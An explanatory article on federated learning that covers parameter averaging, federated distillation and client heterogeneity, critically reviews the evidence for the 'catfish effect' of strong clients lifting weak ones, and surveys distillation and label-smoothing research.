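# Weak, strong and malicious clients in federated learning

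## How does federated learning combine the work of its clients?

Federated learning is a way to train a machine-learning model on data that stays where it is. The participants, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the results of that training to a server. The server combines the clients' results and sends the combined result back to them.

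McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google coined the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is the best training data for a keyboard or photo app, but people have good reason to keep it private. Medicine has a similar problem. Boutros (2026) points out in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that there may be plenty of patients in total, but their records are held by many separate health systems that cannot easily pool them.

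The server never sees the clients' data, so it has to rely on what they send, and each client then receives a model that the others have helped to shape. A client with a poor or unusually good model can therefore affect all the others, and so can a dishonest client. The size of the effect depends partly on what the clients send, which may be their models' parameters or predictions.

### Averaging parameters

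A neural network can be treated here as a long list of numbers, called its parameters. A small digit-reading network in McMahan and colleagues' experiments had 199,210 of them. Training changes these numbers step by step to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples.

The standard method, federated averaging or FedAvg, works in rounds. The server picks some of the available clients at random and sends each of them the current parameters. Each client carries on training from there, on its own data, and sends its new parameters back. The server then takes their mean, giving each client a weight in proportion to its number of training examples:

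w = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

Here w_k stands for the parameters that client k returns, n_k is the number of examples it holds, and n is the total number of examples across the clients in that round. The server sends out the new w at the start of the next round. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, describes FedAvg and its variants as still among the most popular algorithms in practice.

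Suppose a model has a single parameter and three clients. Client A has 600 examples and returns 2.0, client B has 300 and returns 2.2, and client C has 100 and returns 5.0. The server weights each value by the client's share of the examples and computes 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 5.0 = 2.36. Without client C the mean would be about 2.07. With equal weights it would be about 3.07, so weighting by sample count considerably reduces C's influence. *Federated Mutual Learning* (Shen, Jia and colleagues, 2020), however, ignores the sample counts and takes the plain mean.

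One reason to use the weights n_k / n is that, if each client takes just one training step using all its data, a round gives the same result as one step of ordinary training on the pooled data. Client k returns w − η·g_k, where g_k is the gradient of its average loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and η is the step size. The weighted mean of these is w − η·Σ (n_k / n)·g_k, and the sum is the gradient of the average loss over all n examples.

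FedAvg does not preserve this exact match. Phones have slow and patchy connections, so McMahan and colleagues chose to save rounds of communication by letting each client take many steps before it reports. A client that makes E passes over its n_k examples in batches of B takes E·n_k / B steps. With five passes and batches of ten, client A takes 300 steps and client C takes 50. A client with more data thus gets more weight in the mean and also trains for longer before each report.

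All clients must start the round from the same parameters. Two networks that start from different random numbers can learn the same task but organize it differently, so that parameters in the same position have different functions in each network. Averaging them position by position can then produce a useless model. McMahan and colleagues showed this in 2016 with two digit-reading networks, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower loss on the full dataset than either network. Plain averaging also requires every client to use the same network design, because it matches parameters by position.

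### Exchanging predictions

A hospital or a company may want to design its own model, or may not want to reveal it. The clients' model parameters then can't be averaged position by position, but the clients can agree on a set of public examples, run their own models on it, and share the outputs. This is called federated distillation. *TallyTrain* (2026) traces it to a 2018 proposal by Jeong and colleagues, in which clients exchanged their average output for each class.

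Distillation is older than federated learning and was not designed for privacy. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it to transfer what a large model had learned to a small one. A classifier gives a probability for every possible class, and the probabilities of the wrong classes carry information too. In their example, a picture of a BMW has a very small probability of being classified as a garbage truck, but this is still many times higher than the probability for a carrot. An ordinary label contains only "BMW", while the full list of probabilities also reflects the resemblance to the truck. The small model trains to reproduce this full list, which Hinton and colleagues call soft targets.

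When a model gives one class nearly all the probability, the other probabilities are too close to zero to have much effect on training. Hinton and colleagues therefore flatten the distribution. A network first produces a raw score z_i, called a logit, for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities by dividing each exp(z_i / T) by the sum over all classes. T is the temperature, normally 1. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 1, and about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at T = 4. Raising the temperature keeps the classes in the same order but gives the unlikely ones more probability.

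Li and Wang (2019), in *FedMD*, turned this into a procedure for clients with different models. Each client first trains on the public data and then on its private data. After that, every round has five steps:

1. Each client computes its class scores on the public examples and sends them to the server.
2. The server averages the scores.
3. Each client downloads the average.
4. Each client trains its own model to come closer to the average on the public examples.
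5. Each client trains for a few more passes on its private data.

How close is "closer"? A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a target list of probabilities p and a model's list q, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i · ln(p_i / q_i)

It is zero when the two lists agree and positive otherwise. Suppose clients A, B and C each classify one public photograph as a cat, a dog or a fox, and the server takes the plain mean of their probabilities:

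| | Cat | Dog | Fox | KL divergence from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.171 |
| Client B | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Client C | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.085 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | |

For client C the sum is 0.7·ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 = 0.0851. If training moves C's output to 0.65, 0.22 and 0.13, the divergence drops to about 0.007. The result depends on the order of the two lists. With C's original output as the target and the mean as the model's output, it would be 0.092. Client A is the most confident that the photograph shows a cat and is the furthest from the mean, so training on the mean makes it less confident.

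Li and Wang average the logits rather than the probabilities. They nearly always use equal weights, although in one set of experiments they slightly reduced the weight of two weaker models. *Out-of-Distribution Federated Distillation with Domain-Aware Proxy* (2026) weights each client by the size of its private dataset, as FedAvg does. If the clients had 600, 300 and 100 private examples, the mean above would become 0.80, 0.135 and 0.065. The public examples don't need labels. In *Who to Trust?* (2025) they have none, and the clients' combined predictions serve as the labels.

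Distillation can also keep a shared model at the server, which makes it easier to compare with FedAvg. *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) presents the two methods as a single algorithm. In both, the server sends out its parameters and the clients train on their private data. The methods differ only in what the clients send back and how the server uses it. FedAvg clients return parameters, which the server averages. Distillation clients return predictions on the public data, and the server trains its own model on the averaged predictions.

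Distillation can also take place inside one client. In Shen and colleagues' method, each client trains a copy of the shared model alongside a personal model, and the two learn from each other's predictions and from the client's private data. The client then sends the copy to the server for averaging and keeps the personal model.

### Data that differ from client to client

Textbook training methods assume that examples are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that they are all drawn from the same source, independently of each other. Federated data are rarely IID, because a phone holds one person's messages and a hospital holds the records of patients from one district. Researchers call such data non-IID or heterogeneous.

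*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) sorts the differences between clients' data by what varies. The inputs may vary, as when people write the same words in different handwriting. How common a label is may also vary, as with kangaroos, which are found in Australia and in zoos but hardly anywhere else. The same label can cover things that look different, such as parked cars in winter, which are under snow in some places and not in others. The same input can also have different right answers, because people differ in which word they would type next. Finally, some clients have far more data than others.

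Researchers usually imitate these differences by splitting a standard dataset by label. In Shen and colleagues' most extreme setting, each of five clients holds two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs, and no two clients share a class. This is a crude substitute for real federated data, which Avent and colleagues expect to mix several of these differences. How the differences mix was an open question when they wrote.

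Differences between clients' data, known as heterogeneity, make it harder to judge a client's quality. Client C's 5.0 may be exactly right for C's own data. When the same input has different right answers for different clients, no single model can suit them all, and Avent and colleagues suggest that some form of personal model may be essential.

### A few institutions or millions of devices

Researchers distinguish two settings. In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are organisations, usually between two and a hundred. In cross-device federated learning, they are phones or other devices, and there may be millions of them. The range Avent and colleagues give goes up to ten billion.

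The number of clients affects how a round works. A phone typically takes part only while it is charging, idle and on free wi-fi. Avent and colleagues estimate that training usually takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, with 50 to 5,000 devices selected for each, and they expect at least 5% of the selected devices to drop out before finishing. Each phone will probably help train a given model at most once, and the server does not address it by name. A hospital in a cross-silo project, by contrast, has a known identity and can take part in every round.

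Federated learning was first used on phones, and the most prominent examples are still there. Daly and colleagues describe production systems at Google, Apple and Meta, and Google has used the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard. Such systems often add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see the sum of the clients' updates but no single update. Institutions have been slower to adopt federated learning, and their use of it remains limited, according to *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025), which is based on interviews with 21 people who had experience of cross-silo projects. One developer said that the main obstacles are often "organizational or contractual rather than technical".

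### Kinds of client and kinds of attack

Clients differ in the quality of their models and in their intent. A weak client is honest, but its model is small or undertrained, or its data are scarce or noisy. Noise can arise without bad intent. Avent and colleagues give the examples of a low-resolution camera and a user who accidentally marks a recommendation as irrelevant. A strong client is also honest, and its model, trained alone, is clearly better than most of the others. Strength is relative to the other clients, so the same model could be strong among phones and weak among research hospitals. The "catfish effect" is the reported observation that adding one strong model improves weak models more than they improve each other.

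A self-interested client cheats for its own gain but does not want to damage the shared model. The familiar example is the free-rider, which takes the model and contributes nothing, a natural worry when the clients are business competitors. A client can also lie about its sample count, which the server cannot check because it never sees the data. If client C claimed 1,000 examples instead of 100, the mean in the earlier example would rise from 2.36 to about 3.61, much closer to what suits C.

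A malicious client tries to damage or steer the shared model. Theorists usually study the worst case, the Byzantine client, which may send anything. Under parameter averaging, it can send any list of numbers, and a single such client can set the plain mean to any value. Under prediction exchange, at least in Roux and colleagues' version, it can send any list of probabilities, so the entries cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Roux and colleagues also allow the Byzantine clients to work together and to see the honest clients' predictions before sending their own, but they assume that fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine.

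Attacks differ first in how they corrupt a client's update. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data, for instance by swapping labels, and the client then trains on it normally. In model poisoning, the attacker manipulates the update directly. Model poisoning can do anything to the server that data poisoning can, because corrupt data also leads to a corrupt update. It is less clear whether the reverse holds. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger, but in 2019 they knew of no formal result.

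Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse in general, while a backdoor leaves it working normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen. Avent and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them as birds. The finished model recognises ordinary cars but classifies a green car with the mark as a bird. The attacker can also teach the model to classify every green car as a bird, in which case nobody has to alter the picture.

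## What is the catfish effect, and how good was the first evidence?

In a fable popular with business writers, Norwegian fishermen put a catfish into the tank with their live sardines. The catfish keeps the sardines moving, so they survive the trip to market, where they sell for more than frozen ones. Caixin's *Catfish Effect* (2014), a short explainer from the Chinese news outlet, calls this a "supposed practice". People use "catfish effect" to describe how a strong newcomer, such as a new employee or a company entering a market, makes everyone else work harder.

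Shen and colleagues borrowed the name in 2020, when they reported that weak models in their federated system did better after a strong model joined them. The analogy is loose, because the catfish affects the sardines by frightening them, while a strong model can help weak ones only if something it has learned reaches them.

### Federated Mutual Learning

Shen and colleagues call their method Federated Mutual Learning. Each client trains a personal model of any design alongside a copy of the shared model, called the "meme model". The server takes the plain mean of the copies, and each client uses the result as its new copy in the next round.

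Both models train on the same private examples. Each learns partly from the correct labels and partly from the other's predictions, an idea that Shen and colleagues took from earlier work on training two networks together. Unlike FedMD, the method needs no public examples. The two losses are

L_personal = α · C_personal + (1 − α) · KL(p_copy ‖ p_personal)

L_copy = β · C_copy + (1 − β) · KL(p_personal ‖ p_copy)

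C is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. For one example, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. The second term is the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities, with the other model's probabilities as the target. The numbers α and β lie between 0 and 1 and set the balance between learning from the labels and imitating the other model.

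Suppose a photograph shows a cat. The copy gives cat, dog and fox probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the personal model gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The KL term is 0.085 for the personal model and 0.092 for the copy. The cross-entropy is −ln 0.50 = 0.693 for the personal model and −ln 0.70 = 0.357 for the copy. With α = β = 0.5, the personal model's loss is 0.389 and the copy's is 0.224. Giving the cat more probability would lower both parts of the personal model's loss, but for the copy it would lower the cross-entropy and raise the KL term.

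With α = 1 the personal model learns nothing from the copy, so the client is in effect training alone. With β = 1 the copy trains only on the labels, so the shared model develops as it would in FedAvg with equal weights. The personal models can still learn from the shared model, but they don't influence it. A strong personal model can therefore improve the others only if β is below 1 at its own client and α is below 1 at theirs. What it has learned has to pass into its copy, remain after the server averages the copies, and then pass from the new shared model into the weak personal models.

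Shen and colleagues kept α and β fixed in their experiments but do not give the values. They recommend a larger α early in training and a larger β later, because in their experience good personal models improve the shared model mainly at the start, while a good shared model improves the personal ones mainly towards the end. *Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (2024), a survey, similarly warns that the shared model may still be poor in the early rounds and could misguide the clients' own models.

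Shen and colleagues chose the plain mean deliberately. They argue that weighting clients by sample count gives large clients too much influence, and that an attacker could exploit the counts. Their method gives a client with a strong model the same weight as any other, which is one fifth in a group of five.

### What the experiments measured

Shen and colleagues simulated five clients over 200 rounds, with five passes over the private data in each round. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two equally large collections of photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes. Each client received a fifth of the training images, or 10,000 photographs for CIFAR-10.

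In the main comparison, all the models had the same design, and Shen and colleagues measured the shared model's accuracy on 10,000 test images. They tested six combinations of dataset and network, each with one IID split and three increasingly uneven ones. Federated Mutual Learning beat FedAvg in 19 of the 24 cases. The largest gain, from 41.48% to 46.30%, came on CIFAR-100 when no two clients had a class in common. However, five of the 19 wins were by less than 0.1 percentage points, or fewer than ten test images. The paper reports a single figure for each case and no spread between runs, so differences this small could easily be luck.

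An earlier draft of the paper suggests that such results depend heavily on the details of training. In that draft, Federated Mutual Learning scored 82.66% and FedAvg 74.86% on an IID split of CIFAR-10, using a network called CNN2. In the later version, both methods did better and were about equal, with 87.41% for Federated Mutual Learning and 87.49% for FedAvg.

Another experiment is closer to the catfish effect, because the clients' personal models differed in design. The data were again an IID split of CIFAR-10, and the shared model was LeNet5.

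| Personal model | Clients | Design |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 1 | Fully connected layers only |
| LeNet5 | 1 | An early convolutional network, which looks for small patterns across the picture |
| CNN1 | 1 | Two convolutional layers, with 6 and 16 channels |
| CNN2 | 2 | Three convolutional layers, with 128 channels each |

Every client's personal model reached a higher accuracy than its best when trained alone. This was true even for the two clients with CNN2, whose networks were much larger than the shared one.

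This is evidence that joining helps, but it does not show a catfish effect. A client that trains alone learns from 10,000 photographs, while the shared model carries information from all 50,000, so the extra data could account for the whole gain. To isolate the effect of the strong models, Shen and colleagues needed to compare this group with one containing only weak models, but their plot shows no such group.

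### One paragraph of evidence

The catfish effect itself takes up one paragraph in the paper's discussion section. The paragraph has no table, plot or accuracy figures, and it does not give the number of runs. Nor does it say which networks were the catfish and which were the sardines. Shen and colleagues make two claims in it:

- Weak models do better in a group with a strong model than in a group of weak models only.
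- A badly trained model has little effect on the other clients.

The first claim at least makes the right comparison, but it matters whether Shen and colleagues added the strong client to the weak group or replaced a weak client with it. If they added it to four weak clients, they also added its 10,000 photographs, and the weak models might have gained just as much from a fifth weak client.

The second claim is harder to interpret, because "badly-trained" could mean several things. A client may have a poor personal model but good data. Its copy still learns from correct labels, so the update it sends may be reasonable. A client with wrong labels would corrupt its copy as well as its personal model. The claim also does not extend to malicious clients, which can send the server any copy they like. Shen and colleagues tested no attacks and only suggested that the observation might inspire future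 research on adversarial training.

The two claims are in some tension because strong and bad models influence the others by the same route. A β low enough to let a strong model's knowledge through will also let a bad model's mistakes through. Both claims could still be true, since the labels match a strong model's correct answers and not a bad model's mistakes, but this would need to be measured.

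Shen and colleagues also say that the effect does not occur in FedAvg. This is true in a narrow sense, because a client with a larger network cannot take part in FedAvg. But a client can also be strong because it has better data or has trained for longer. *OCD-FL* (2024), which proposes a method for clients to choose peers to average with, argues that weak models always benefit from strong ones. Let W* be the best possible parameters, W₁ the strong model's and W₂ the weak model's. The argument assumes that a model is better the closer its parameters are to W*. It then follows from the triangle inequality that

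‖W* − (W₁ + W₂)/2‖ ≤ ½‖W* − W₁‖ + ½‖W* − W₂‖ ≤ ‖W* − W₂‖

The average is thus never further from the best parameters than the weak model was, but it can be further from them than the strong model was. For example, if there is one parameter and its best value is 0, a strong model at 1 and a weak one at 5 average to 3, which is further from 0 than the strong model was. If they are at −1 and 2, they average to 0.5, which is closer to 0 than either was.

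The argument's weak point is its assumption about distance. McMahan and colleagues got a bad model when they averaged networks with different starting parameters, so a short distance between parameters is not a reliable sign of quality. Still, the argument gives a reason to doubt that weak models are always harmless, and to expect something like a catfish effect under parameter averaging too, at least when the models start from the same parameters.

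### The 2023 version and later work

The paper appeared in a journal in August 2023 with the catfish paragraph reworded. Shen and colleagues now call the effect "a novel phenomenon". In 2020 they had written, rather unclearly, that it never happens in FedAvg "in some case", and the new version drops this qualification. The second claim, now worded more clearly, is that a poorly trained model "has little effect on the overall performance of other clients". The paper still gives no measurements for either claim. The journal version also lists 400 rounds for CIFAR-10 instead of 200, but all the accuracies in the main table are unchanged, so one of the two round counts is probably a mistake.

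No one appears to have published a replication under the name "catfish effect", but other researchers have built on the general method. In *Regularized Mutual Learning for Personalized Federated Learning*, Yang, Tian and Zhang (2021) also trained two models at each client and added a penalty for moving too far from the previous round's models. They do report the spread of their results. On CIFAR-10, with ten clients active in each round, their shared model reached 49.48% ± 0.24, against 45.08% ± 0.06 for FedAvg.

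One experiment by Yang and colleagues has some bearing on the catfish effect. They gave every client a small neural network as its personal model and used logistic regression, a simpler classifier, as the shared model. On synthetic data the shared model reached 80.16% or 80.59%, depending on the strength of the penalty. When the personal models were logistic regression too, it reached 80.44%, so stronger personal models made almost no difference to the shared model. When the shared model was also a neural network, it reached 84.71%. All the clients had the same pair of models, so the experiment couldn't show whether strong clients help weak ones. But the result suggests that a simple shared model can be a bottleneck, and in Shen and colleagues' mixed group everything CNN2 learned had to pass through LeNet5.

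*Transforming Gaps into Gains* (2025) similarly criticizes existing forms of federated mutual learning for matching only the outputs of the private model and the go-between model, which it says transfers knowledge "only at shallow levels". *DFML* (2024) extends mutual learning to clients with different designs and no server. That setting would be another natural place to look for a catfish effect.

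### What a proper test needs

A proper test would change the strength of one client's model and keep everything else the same. For example, five clients could each hold 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs from an IID split, with small networks at clients 1 to 4 in every group:

| Group | Client 5's personal model | Client 5's β |
|---|---|---|
| Weak only | Small network | 0.5 |
| Strong | Large network | 0.5 |
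| Badly trained | Small network, frozen after a few training steps | 0.5 |
| Disconnected | Any | 1 |

Client 5 would have the same photographs in all four groups. The difference between the strong group and the weak-only group would be the catfish effect as Shen and colleagues describe it. In the disconnected group, client 5 would contribute its data, but its personal model would not influence the other clients. Their results would be the baseline for both claims, since a strong model should improve on them and a harmful one should lower them.

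The researchers should compare only clients 1 to 4. If all five clients score 60% and a strong newcomer with 80% replaces the fifth, the group's average rises to 64% without any other client improving.

They would also need repeated runs. Within each run, all four groups should have the same data split and, wherever the designs match, the same starting parameters. Both the split and the parameters should change between runs. In the journal version, each client has 2,000 private test photographs. At 70% accuracy, that gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000), or about one percentage point, excluding variation from training. A one-point gain at one client in one run would therefore be very weak evidence of a real improvement.

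To test the second claim, the researchers would need to decide in advance what counts as "little effect", because a few noisy runs could miss a real drop. They could also increase the number of badly trained clients from one to two or three, to see how many it takes to cause harm.

Separate runs could then make client 5 strong by giving it more photographs while keeping its network small. Tests of a network pretrained on other pictures belong with these runs, because pretraining adds outside data. Repeating the test with a larger shared model would show whether LeNet5 limits how much the weak clients can gain.

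## Why would a stronger model lift a weaker one?

Researchers call a model that supplies soft targets a teacher, and a model that trains on them a student. Hinton and colleagues thought that students improve because soft targets show which classes resemble each other, as with the BMW and the garbage truck. A strong model's soft targets should reflect these resemblances more accurately than a weak model's. If this explanation is right, strong clients should make better teachers, and we would expect a catfish effect.

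The other explanation is regularisation, which is anything in training that keeps a model from fitting its training examples too closely. With an ordinary label, the target probability for the correct class is 1. A network can only approach this by making its scores more and more extreme, and it often ends up overconfident. Soft targets are less extreme. If this is why they help, a weak teacher might do nearly as well as a strong one.

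Both explanations could be partly right. Separating them requires replacing a weak teacher with a strong one and measuring the difference. Shen, Jia and colleagues described this comparison in their catfish paragraph but gave no figures.

### Two networks that teach each other

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues made this comparison in *Deep Mutual Learning* (2017), which Federated Mutual Learning builds on. They trained two networks together from scratch, without clients or a server. Both networks used the same 50,000 CIFAR-100 photographs, which avoided the main problem with Shen, Jia and colleagues' mixed group, where a model could gain from extra data. Each network's loss added the same two parts as in Federated Mutual Learning, but without the weights α and β.

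Zhang and colleagues paired three networks of very different sizes: ResNet-32 with 0.5 million parameters, MobileNet with 3.3 million and WRN-28-10 with 36.5 million. Their accuracies on the 10,000 test photographs, in percent, were:

| Network | Alone | With ResNet-32 | With MobileNet | With WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 68.99 | 71.19 and 70.75 | 71.10 | 70.73 |
| MobileNet | 73.65 | 76.13 | 76.21 and 76.10 | 77.39 |
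| WRN-28-10 | 78.69 | 78.96 | 80.28 | 80.28 and 80.08 |

(The paper lists the gain from 68.99 to 71.19 as 1.20 points, but it is 2.20.)

The pairs of identical small networks are the control, since they contain no strong model. MobileNet gained about 2.5 points when paired with another MobileNet and 3.7 when paired with WRN-28-10, so the strong partner added about 1.2 points. ResNet-32 gained at least as much from another ResNet-32 as from WRN-28-10, so the strong partner gave it no extra benefit.

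Weaker partners also helped. MobileNet did about as well with ResNet-32 as with a second MobileNet. WRN-28-10 gained 1.59 points from MobileNet, as much as from another WRN-28-10, but only 0.27 from ResNet-32.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how much these figures vary between runs. With 10,000 test photographs, the difference between two accuracies near 77% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, not counting variation from training. The extra 1.2 points for MobileNet are about twice that, so they are probably real but not certain.

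Results were similar on a second dataset, Market-1501, where the task is to find the same pedestrian in photographs from different cameras. MobileNet trained alone scored 46.07 in mean average precision, a measure of how high the right photographs rank. It scored 52.87 when trained with InceptionV1, which scored 65.26 alone. Two MobileNets trained together scored 52.95 and 51.26.

Zhang and colleagues draw on both explanations to account for why two networks can help each other when neither starts out better. Both networks soon learn the correct labels of the training images, but because they start from different parameters, they differ in which classes they rate next most likely. Each network therefore learns to give some probability to the classes the other rates next most likely. The average entropy of the predictions, which is zero when one class has all the probability, was 1.71 on the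 training images after mutual learning and 0.26 after training alone. When Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the parameters, the training loss rose much less in the mutually trained network than in the one trained alone. Earlier research had linked this kind of robustness to better results on new data.

In an experiment with five MobileNets, Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they trained each network on the average prediction of the other four than when they trained it to match the four separately. They suggest that averaging concentrates the probability on the correct class, which removes some of what makes soft targets useful. The server in FedMD also sends out an average prediction, although its average is over clients with different data and is computed on public examples.

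### Bad teachers and reversed teaching

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (Yuan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) went further and used plainly bad teachers, which were fixed before the student started training. The student was MobileNetV2, a small network that scored 68.38% on CIFAR-100 when trained alone. The results below are means and standard deviations over three runs.

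| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, after one pass over the data | 15.48 | 70.65 ± 0.35 |
| ResNet50, after 50 passes | 45.82 | 71.45 ± 0.23 |
| ResNeXt29, after 50 passes | 51.94 | 71.52 ± 0.27 |
| ResNet18, fully trained | 75.87 | 71.05 ± 0.16 |
| ResNet50, fully trained | 78.16 | 71.04 ± 0.20 |
| DenseNet121, fully trained | 79.04 | 71.29 ± 0.23 |
| ResNeXt29, fully trained | 81.03 | 71.65 ± 0.41 |

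A teacher that misclassified five out of six images still raised the student's accuracy by 2.27 points. The best teacher was about 65 points more accurate but raised the student's accuracy by 3.27 points, only one point more. The half-trained ResNet50 was even a slightly better teacher than the fully trained one.

Yuan and colleagues also used weak models to teach strong ones. ResNet18 rose from 75.87% to 77.28% with the weaker MobileNetV2 as its teacher, a gain of 1.41 points. It gained only 1.2 to 1.3 points with the stronger ResNet50 as its teacher.

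The effect was less dependable on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. A ResNet18 with 9.41% accuracy raised MobileNetV2's accuracy by 1.16 points, compared with 1.64 for a fully trained ResNet18. But it raised the accuracy of ShuffleNetV2, another small network, by only 0.15 points, compared with 0.68 for the fully trained model.

### The link to label smoothing

Yuan and colleagues explain these results by comparing distillation with label smoothing, an older form of regularisation that needs no teacher. Let q be the ordinary label, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, and let u give each of K classes the same probability, 1/K. Label smoothing trains the model on a mixture of the two:

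q′ = (1 − λ)·q + λ·u

The cross-entropy between a target q and the model's probabilities p is H(q, p) = −Σ q_i · ln p_i. It is linear in the target, so it splits into two parts:

H(q′, p) = (1 − λ)·H(q, p) + λ·H(u, p)

Since H(u, p) = KL(u ‖ p) + H(u), where H(u) is the entropy of u and does not depend on the model, label smoothing amounts to minimising

(1 − λ)·H(q, p) + λ·KL(u ‖ p)

Distillation at temperature 1, from a teacher with probabilities t, minimises

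(1 − λ)·H(q, p) + λ·KL(t ‖ p)

The only difference is that t has replaced u, so label smoothing is distillation from a teacher that gives every class equal probability. The personal model's loss in Federated Mutual Learning has the same form, with λ = 1 − α and the client's copy of the shared model as the teacher. A high temperature flattens the teacher's probabilities towards u, which would explain why even a poor teacher can help.

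The argument depends on the term with the correct labels. At temperature 1, distillation is the same as training on the single target (1 − λ)·q + λ·t. Suppose again that a photograph shows a cat and the classes are cat, dog and fox:

| Teacher's probabilities | Target at λ = 0.3 | Target at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.91, 0.06, 0.03 | 0.73, 0.18, 0.09 |
| Uniform: 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 |
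| Wrong: 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.76, 0.09, 0.15 | 0.28, 0.27, 0.45 |

With the wrong teacher, "cat" stays far ahead of "fox" in the student's target at λ = 0.3, but at λ = 0.9 the student learns to label the cat a fox. In general, the correct class c stays ahead of a wrong class j as long as λ·(t_j − t_c) < 1 − λ. This always holds when λ is below one half. At λ = 0.9, it fails once the teacher's probability for the wrong class exceeds its probability for the correct class by more than about 0.11.

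A student can lose accuracy even when its training target gives the correct class the highest probability. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) replaced a ResNet50 teacher with the uniform distribution u and trained ResNet18 students on Tiny-ImageNet, with ten runs per setting. The students scored 50.3% without a teacher and at most 50.4% with the real one. With a weight of λ = 0.5 on u, they scored 51.2%, even though u contains no knowledge of the classes. With λ = 0.9, they scored only 23.6%, although the target still gave the correct class 0.1045 and every other class 0.0045.

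Yuan and colleagues always gave their students correct labels, and they chose the temperature and λ by trying many values, which can reduce a bad teacher's influence. A federated client usually doesn't know how good its teachers are. In FedMD, clients also use no labels when they train towards the average scores, so λ is effectively 1 in that step. The finding that bad teachers are harmless therefore applies more directly to Federated Mutual Learning than to prediction exchange.

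### How much does the teacher's knowledge matter?

Yuan and colleagues' own controls do not rule out a role for the teacher's knowledge. Plain label smoothing raised MobileNetV2 by 0.94 points, compared with 2.67 for distillation from a fully trained ResNet18. For a ResNet18 student, however, label smoothing did as well as distillation. Yuan and colleagues also built an artificial teacher that gives the correct class 99% and divides the rest equally, then flattened its output with a high temperature. This teacher raised MobileNetV2 by 2.50 points. It contains no information about which classes are alike, so most of the gain from distillation did not require that information.

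Tang, Shivanna and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation*, split the gain into parts. They trained a ResNet-20 student with a ResNet-56 teacher on CIFAR-100, four times for each method:

| Training target | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 72.51 ± 0.27 |
| Label smoothing | 73.87 ± 0.16 |
| Labels and class resemblances only | 74.30 ± 0.17 |
| Labels and the teacher's confidence in the correct class only | 75.08 ± 0.16 |
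| Full distillation | 75.94 ± 0.26 |

Label smoothing accounts for 1.36 of the 3.43 points, or about 40%. The share was similar on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The fourth row suggests another explanation besides resemblance and regularisation. For that row, Tang and colleagues kept the probability that the teacher gives to the correct class of each image and spread the rest evenly over the other classes. The student then learns which images are easy and which are hard, but not which classes look alike. They show that distillation gives more weight, on average, to images on which the teacher is confident, so the student learns more from the easy ones.

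Sultan (2023), in *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing*, objects to treating distillation and label smoothing as equivalent. The label smoothing term, KL(u ‖ p), always makes a model less certain. The distillation term, KL(t ‖ p), makes it about as certain as its teacher, which may be more certain than it would have become alone. Sultan tested this on four text classification tasks, with the language network BERT as the teacher and DistilBERT, a smaller version, as the student. On one task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same, the student's average entropy was 0.11 with ordinary training, 0.05 with distillation and 0.69 with label smoothing, which is practically an even split between two classes. Distillation was also the most accurate on this task, at 82.0%, against 81.0% for ordinary training and 80.3% for label smoothing.

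Sultan's results refute the claim that distillation works only by making models less confident. They give less support to the idea that stronger teachers are better. DistilBERT did slightly better on three of the four tasks when it learned from another DistilBERT than when it learned from BERT. Sultan suggests that the student had too little data to imitate the larger model properly. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences in accuracy are weak evidence.

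A more accurate teacher also doesn't always produce a more accurate student. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) trained one digit-reading teacher with label smoothing and another without it. The smoothed teacher made fewer errors (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student made more (0.91% against 0.74%). They argue that smoothing erases the differences between individual images, so that every 2 looks equally like a 7. This supports Hinton and colleagues' original explanation, because the more accurate teacher had lost information about how much each image resembles other digits.

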